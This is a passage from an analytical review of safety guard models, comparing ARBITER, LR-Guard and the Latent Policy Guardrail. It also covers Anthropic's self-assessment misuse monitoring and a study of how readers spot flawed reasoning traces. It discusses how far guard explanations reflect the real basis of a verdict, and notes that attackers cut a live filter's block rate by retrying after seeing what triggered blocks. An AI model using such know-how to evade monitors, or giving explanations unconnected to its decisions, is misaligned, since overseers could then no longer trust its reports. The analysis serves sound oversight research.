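The verdict seems to be the better guide in those cases. The comparison reached the correct label for about 80% of the prompts, while ARBITER's published error rates on this dataset imply that its verdicts are correct about 86% of the time on a balanced sample. If the comparison always gives one of the two labels, the verdict was right in roughly two-thirds of the conflicts, so overruling it whenever the reasoning conflicted with it would make ARBITER less accurate.

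### Whether arguing both sides helps

Islam and colleagues also trained the same base model without reasoning, and with a single line of reasoning in place of the two cases. They trained on three datasets in turn and tested each guard on all three. These are the average F1 scores over the nine combinations:

| Training target | Ordinary loss | ARBITER's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Label and quoted words only | 78.3 | not reported |
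| One line of reasoning | 69.7 | 78.9 |
| Both cases and a comparison | 73.4 | 79.9 |

ARBITER beats the version without reasoning by 1.6 points, but the two were also trained with different losses. When both used the ordinary loss, adding the two cases lowered F1 by about 5 points on average, and F1 fell in eight of the nine combinations. The most important missing comparison is a guard without reasoning trained with the loss that gives more weight to the label. That loss could well help this guard too, since it also has to output quoted words and formatting.

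Arguing both sides beat a single line of reasoning under either loss, which supports the idea behind ARBITER, at least among guards that reason. But ARBITER was slower than a guard without reasoning, taking 0.664 seconds per prompt compared with 0.067.

### Deleting the words the guard quotes

Islam and colleagues accept that a plausible trace may not show how a model decided, so they base their claim of faithfulness on the quoted words. They took unsafe prompts that ARBITER had labelled correctly, deleted the quoted words and ran the guard again. The average probability of "unsafe" fell from 0.99 to between 0.19 and 0.56, depending on the training and test data.

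This shows that the verdict depends on words in the prompt, but it doesn't test the trace, because ARBITER writes a new trace for each shortened prompt. The test is also fairly easy to pass. Suppose a guard flags the message about the flatmate's locked bedroom and quotes "How do I get in without the key?" Without that sentence, the message contains only the facts that the flatmate is away, her door is locked and a charger is inside. Almost any working guard would allow it, including one that never reasons. Deleting the same number of words elsewhere in the prompt would be a useful control, but Islam and colleagues don't report one.

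The test could still reveal when a guard quotes irrelevant words. If the guard had quoted "My laptop charger is in there", deleting that sentence should leave the verdict at "unsafe", and an auditor would know that the quotation was a poor explanation. The weakest result came from the ARBITER trained and tested on WildGuardMix. Deleting every quoted phrase left its average probability of "unsafe" at 0.56, so it probably still flagged many of those prompts for reasons it hadn't quoted.

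### LR-Guard compresses the two cases

In October 2026, the same team published LR-Guard, a version of ARBITER that reaches its verdict without writing out the cases (*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*). LR-Guard adds 32 special tokens after the prompt: eight for the safe case, eight for the unsafe case and sixteen for the comparison. The tokens are the same for every prompt, but as the model reads them, their internal states take in information from the prompt and from the special tokens before them. This all happens in a single pass, whereas CoLaGuard and LatentGuard, two other latent guards from 2026, compute their internal steps one after another.

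During training, ARBITER acts as the teacher. For each of the three stages, the team summarises ARBITER's internal states as a vector h and LR-Guard's as a vector z, and adds this to the loss:

1 − cos(h, z)

The term is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. If ARBITER got the label wrong, the team drops the term for the comparison and cuts the weight of the other two terms to a quarter. The guard also learns directly from the correct labels.

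A separate set of trained weights can turn the internal states back into text. An operator who wants to inspect a decision switches these weights on, and the model writes out the safe case, the unsafe case or the comparison, having learned to reproduce what ARBITER wrote. The F1 scores below average three training datasets, each tested on its own test set and on the other two:

| Guard | F1, own test set | F1, other test sets | Seconds per prompt, one at a time | Seconds per prompt, batches of 50 |
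|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARBITER | 86.2 | 76.4 | 9.82 | 0.664 |
| LR-Guard | 86.9 | 76.3 | 0.51 | 0.061 |
| LR-Guard, writing the traces too | 86.9 | 76.3 | 2.80 | 0.145 |

Dropping the written reasoning did not detectably reduce accuracy in these tests. LR-Guard was 19.4 times as fast as ARBITER on single prompts and 10.9 times as fast in batches, where its speed is close to that of the guard without reasoning in the ARBITER study. The single-prompt figure may overstate LR-Guard's advantage, because ARBITER's 9.82 seconds is surprisingly slow given that LR-Guard needs only about 2.3 extra seconds to write all three texts.

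LR-Guard also quotes the unsafe words about as accurately as ARBITER. The team doesn't report results for a version trained the same way but without the 32 slots, so the scores don't show whether the slots do any useful reasoning. LR-Guard might match ARBITER simply because a guard doesn't need the two cases for these datasets.

### What a reconstructed trace can explain

The reconstructed traces resemble ARBITER's, with an average semantic similarity between 0.83 and 0.89 across training and test sets. This is the cosine between numerical representations of the two texts, and identical texts would score 1. The study gives no baseline, such as the similarity between traces about two different prompts, which could also be high because every trace follows the same template and discusses safety. A small change can also reverse the meaning without changing the score much, such as replacing "the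 message mentions her agreement" with "the message does not mention her agreement".

A human check gives a better idea of the quality. One annotator compared reconstructed traces with ARBITER's for 100 prompts, half of them unsafe:

| What the annotator checked | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Safe case keeps its meaning | 89% |
| Unsafe case keeps its meaning | 95% |
| Comparison keeps its meaning | 84% |
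| All three keep their meaning | 72% |
| Comparison agrees with LR-Guard's label | 85% |

With 100 prompts, the last figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, and with only one annotator, there is no way to measure disagreement between annotators. Even so, an operator who requested traces for 1,000 decisions should expect about 150 to support the opposite verdict. Training may be part of the cause. The team stops LR-Guard from copying ARBITER's internal comparison when ARBITER was wrong, but describes no such exception for the text. LR-Guard may therefore learn the right label and the wrong explanation from the same example.

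All of these measures except the last compare the text with ARBITER's, and ARBITER is a different model. Suppose ARBITER labels the flatmate's bedroom example "safe" and LR-Guard labels it "unsafe". A text that perfectly reproduced ARBITER's argument that the writer only wants her own charger would score 1 for similarity, but it would explain a verdict that LR-Guard didn't give.

The reconstructed text also can't have caused the verdict, because LR-Guard writes it afterwards. At best, the two share a cause, which requires the 32 slots to affect both the verdict and the text.

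The slots influence the guard's verdict. The team tested this by taking the slots' internal states from one prompt and putting them into another of similar length, using source prompts that the guard had labelled correctly. The guard's confidence in the correct label generally fell when the two prompts had opposite labels and rose on average when they had the same label.

The second result counts slightly against the claim that the slots hold reasoning about the prompt. States from a different unsafe prompt, perhaps one about stolen passwords, made the guard more confident that the original prompt was unsafe. We would expect this if the slots mainly carried a signal for "unsafe", whereas an argument about one particular prompt shouldn't transfer so well to another.

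No reported test checks whether the reconstructed trace comes from the slots. The model still has access to the original prompt when it reconstructs the trace, so it could write a good imitation of ARBITER from the prompt alone. A tester could swap in another prompt's slots before asking for the trace. If the text stayed the same, it would provide no information about the states that influenced the verdict.

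### Latent Policy Guardrail names the rule

The Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG) works from a written policy. It outputs only a string such as "safe" or "unsafe, policy 4", where the number refers to a rule in the operator's list, so an auditor gets less text but a more specific claim.

Li and colleagues built their guard on Qwen3-4B. Before giving a verdict, the model processes ten latent tokens, four to work out what the user wants and six to find the relevant rules. After each one, a small network converts the model's last internal state into its next input, so the model passes information forward without choosing a word.

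To give these states useful content, Li and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, write the reasoning and short summaries of it. Qwen3-32B was given the correct verdict and the broken rules first, so the traces are label-conditioned. During training, LPG has to reconstruct the summaries from its latent tokens and match the internal state that the model reaches just before the verdict when it reads the full reasoning. Removing the second requirement lowered accuracy on GuardSet-X by nearly 20 points. After training, the components that link the latent tokens to the summaries are discarded, so an operator can't get a trace later.

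| Guard | Accuracy, GuardSet-X | Accuracy, DynaBench (altered) | Average | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPG 4B | 96.9% | 72.2% | 84.5% | 0.75 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 81.7% | 71.8% | 76.7% | 1.30 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 77.3% | 65.0% | 71.1% | 8.38 |
| DynaGuard 4B | 81.0% | 59.5% | 70.2% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 63.1% | 69.3% | 0.24 |

LPG is about 11 times as fast as Qwen3-4B with thinking. It averages 84.5%, but its lead varies widely between benchmarks. It leads by 15 points on GuardSet-X, probably in large part because it trained on 7,491 examples from GuardSet-X's training data. On DynaBench with shuffled and deleted rules, it beats DynaGuard 8B by only 0.4 points. On the unaltered DynaBench, its accuracy is 2 points above DynaGuard 4B's, but its F1 is almost 9 points lower (61.3 against 69.9).

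Unlike the LR-Guard study, this one includes a version with no latent tokens, trained on the same data. The published accuracies on the altered DynaBench correspond to these counts out of 543 conversations:

| Reasoning before the verdict | Correct verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 68.1% |
| Ten latent tokens | 392 | 72.2% |
| Written out in full | 397 | 73.1% |

The latent tokens kept most of the gain from written reasoning in about a fifth of the running time. That gain amounts to only 22 conversations, so some of it could be due to chance. Still, this comparison is better evidence for latent reasoning than a comparison with an unrelated guard.

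LPG's verdicts are also more repeatable. When Li and colleagues ran 100 altered DynaBench examples 15 times with random sampling, LPG's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.27 points, compared with 1.83 for GuardReasoner 3B and 2.65 for Qwen3-4B with thinking. LPG doesn't sample a trace, so less text can change its verdict. An auditor who reruns a disputed message will therefore usually get the same result.

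The rule number is useful to an auditor only if it is right, but Li and colleagues score only the safe-or-unsafe part of the output. They don't report how often LPG names the correct rule, even on GuardSet-X, where exactly one rule decides each label. They also don't report LPG's result on the rule-removal probe that DynaGuard did badly on, although the altered DynaBench includes some examples of that kind.

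### Anthropic's self-assessment

Anthropic routinely uses a post-hoc explanation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. The software adds a short hidden instruction, and Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. Claude also explains in one sentence what led to the assessment.

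This takes little extra computation because Claude has just processed the conversation, and the stored computation can be reused. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the overhead at about ten output tokens and less than 2% more computation. One sentence usually takes more than ten tokens, so that count probably leaves out the explanation.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so the 78% doesn't reflect any harm that classifier missed.

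Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many flags on a busy service. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 out of a million conversations. Self-assessment would catch 780 of them and flag almost 10,000 others, so a single flag is weak evidence. Some of those others might still be real misuse, since Zhang and colleagues report that the system has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified.

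According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's system monitors conversations in the background and groups its flags by organisation each night, so that the safety team sees accounts with many serious ones. The system works much less well as a live filter. In a test, live blocking reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because they could see what triggered a block and try again.

The explanation can help a reviewer decide where to look in a long conversation, but there is less reason to treat it as the cause of the flag. 凤凰网 reports that reinforcement learning graded six things: format, flag, category, subcategory, refusal status and priority. The explanation isn't on that list. If Claude writes the explanation last, where both accounts list it, the flag is already fixed by then, as it is when ThinkGuard writes its critiques.

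### What readers notice in a written trace

The guards in this section give an auditor less text than GuardReasoner does. How much that matters depends partly on what people gain from reading a trace. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 paid online participants. Each participant saw an image with a short scenario, a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers removed an important step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail.

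| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Step missing | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Participants missed about a third of the contradictions and inventions and most of the omissions, even though the first question asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Those who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.12 versus 3.23). Trust and agreement with the verdict were strongly correlated (0.82). Confident wording made errors harder to notice, lowering the share of participants who reported one from 47.0% to 40.5%.

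Omissions are a particular worry for guards because the remaining text can still read well, as it did when GPT-5.5 left the word "exact" out of its account of a SafePyramid rule. Similarly, a trace about the flatmate's bedroom could explain that the writer wants her own charger without mentioning whose room it is.

Six models had the same weakness, catching between 30% and 68% of the omissions. Prompting specifically for missing steps raised detection to 90% but also produced false alarms on half of the sound reasoning.

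Park and colleagues studied moral judgements about images, on which people often disagree. A trained moderator with a written policy might do better, and a trace that flatly contradicts a one-word verdict should be easier to spot than the edits in this study. But the participants had only one case each, and a moderator who reads hundreds of traces a day may check each one less carefully.

If moderators performed like these participants, reading LR-Guard's reconstructed traces would be a poor way to find its mistakes. Of 100 traces, about 15 would contradict the verdict. A moderator would catch about 10 of those, but would also report errors in about 13 of the other 85. A program that compared each trace's conclusion with the label would find these contradictions faster and probably more accurately.

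Neither readers nor programs could tell when a sound argument had no effect on the verdict. An auditor can still test a quoted phrase or a rule number by deleting it and running the guard again. This test doesn't require a trace, and it is quick with a fast guard. LR-Guard, running in batches, would take about a minute to recheck 1,000 flagged messages with their quoted words removed.
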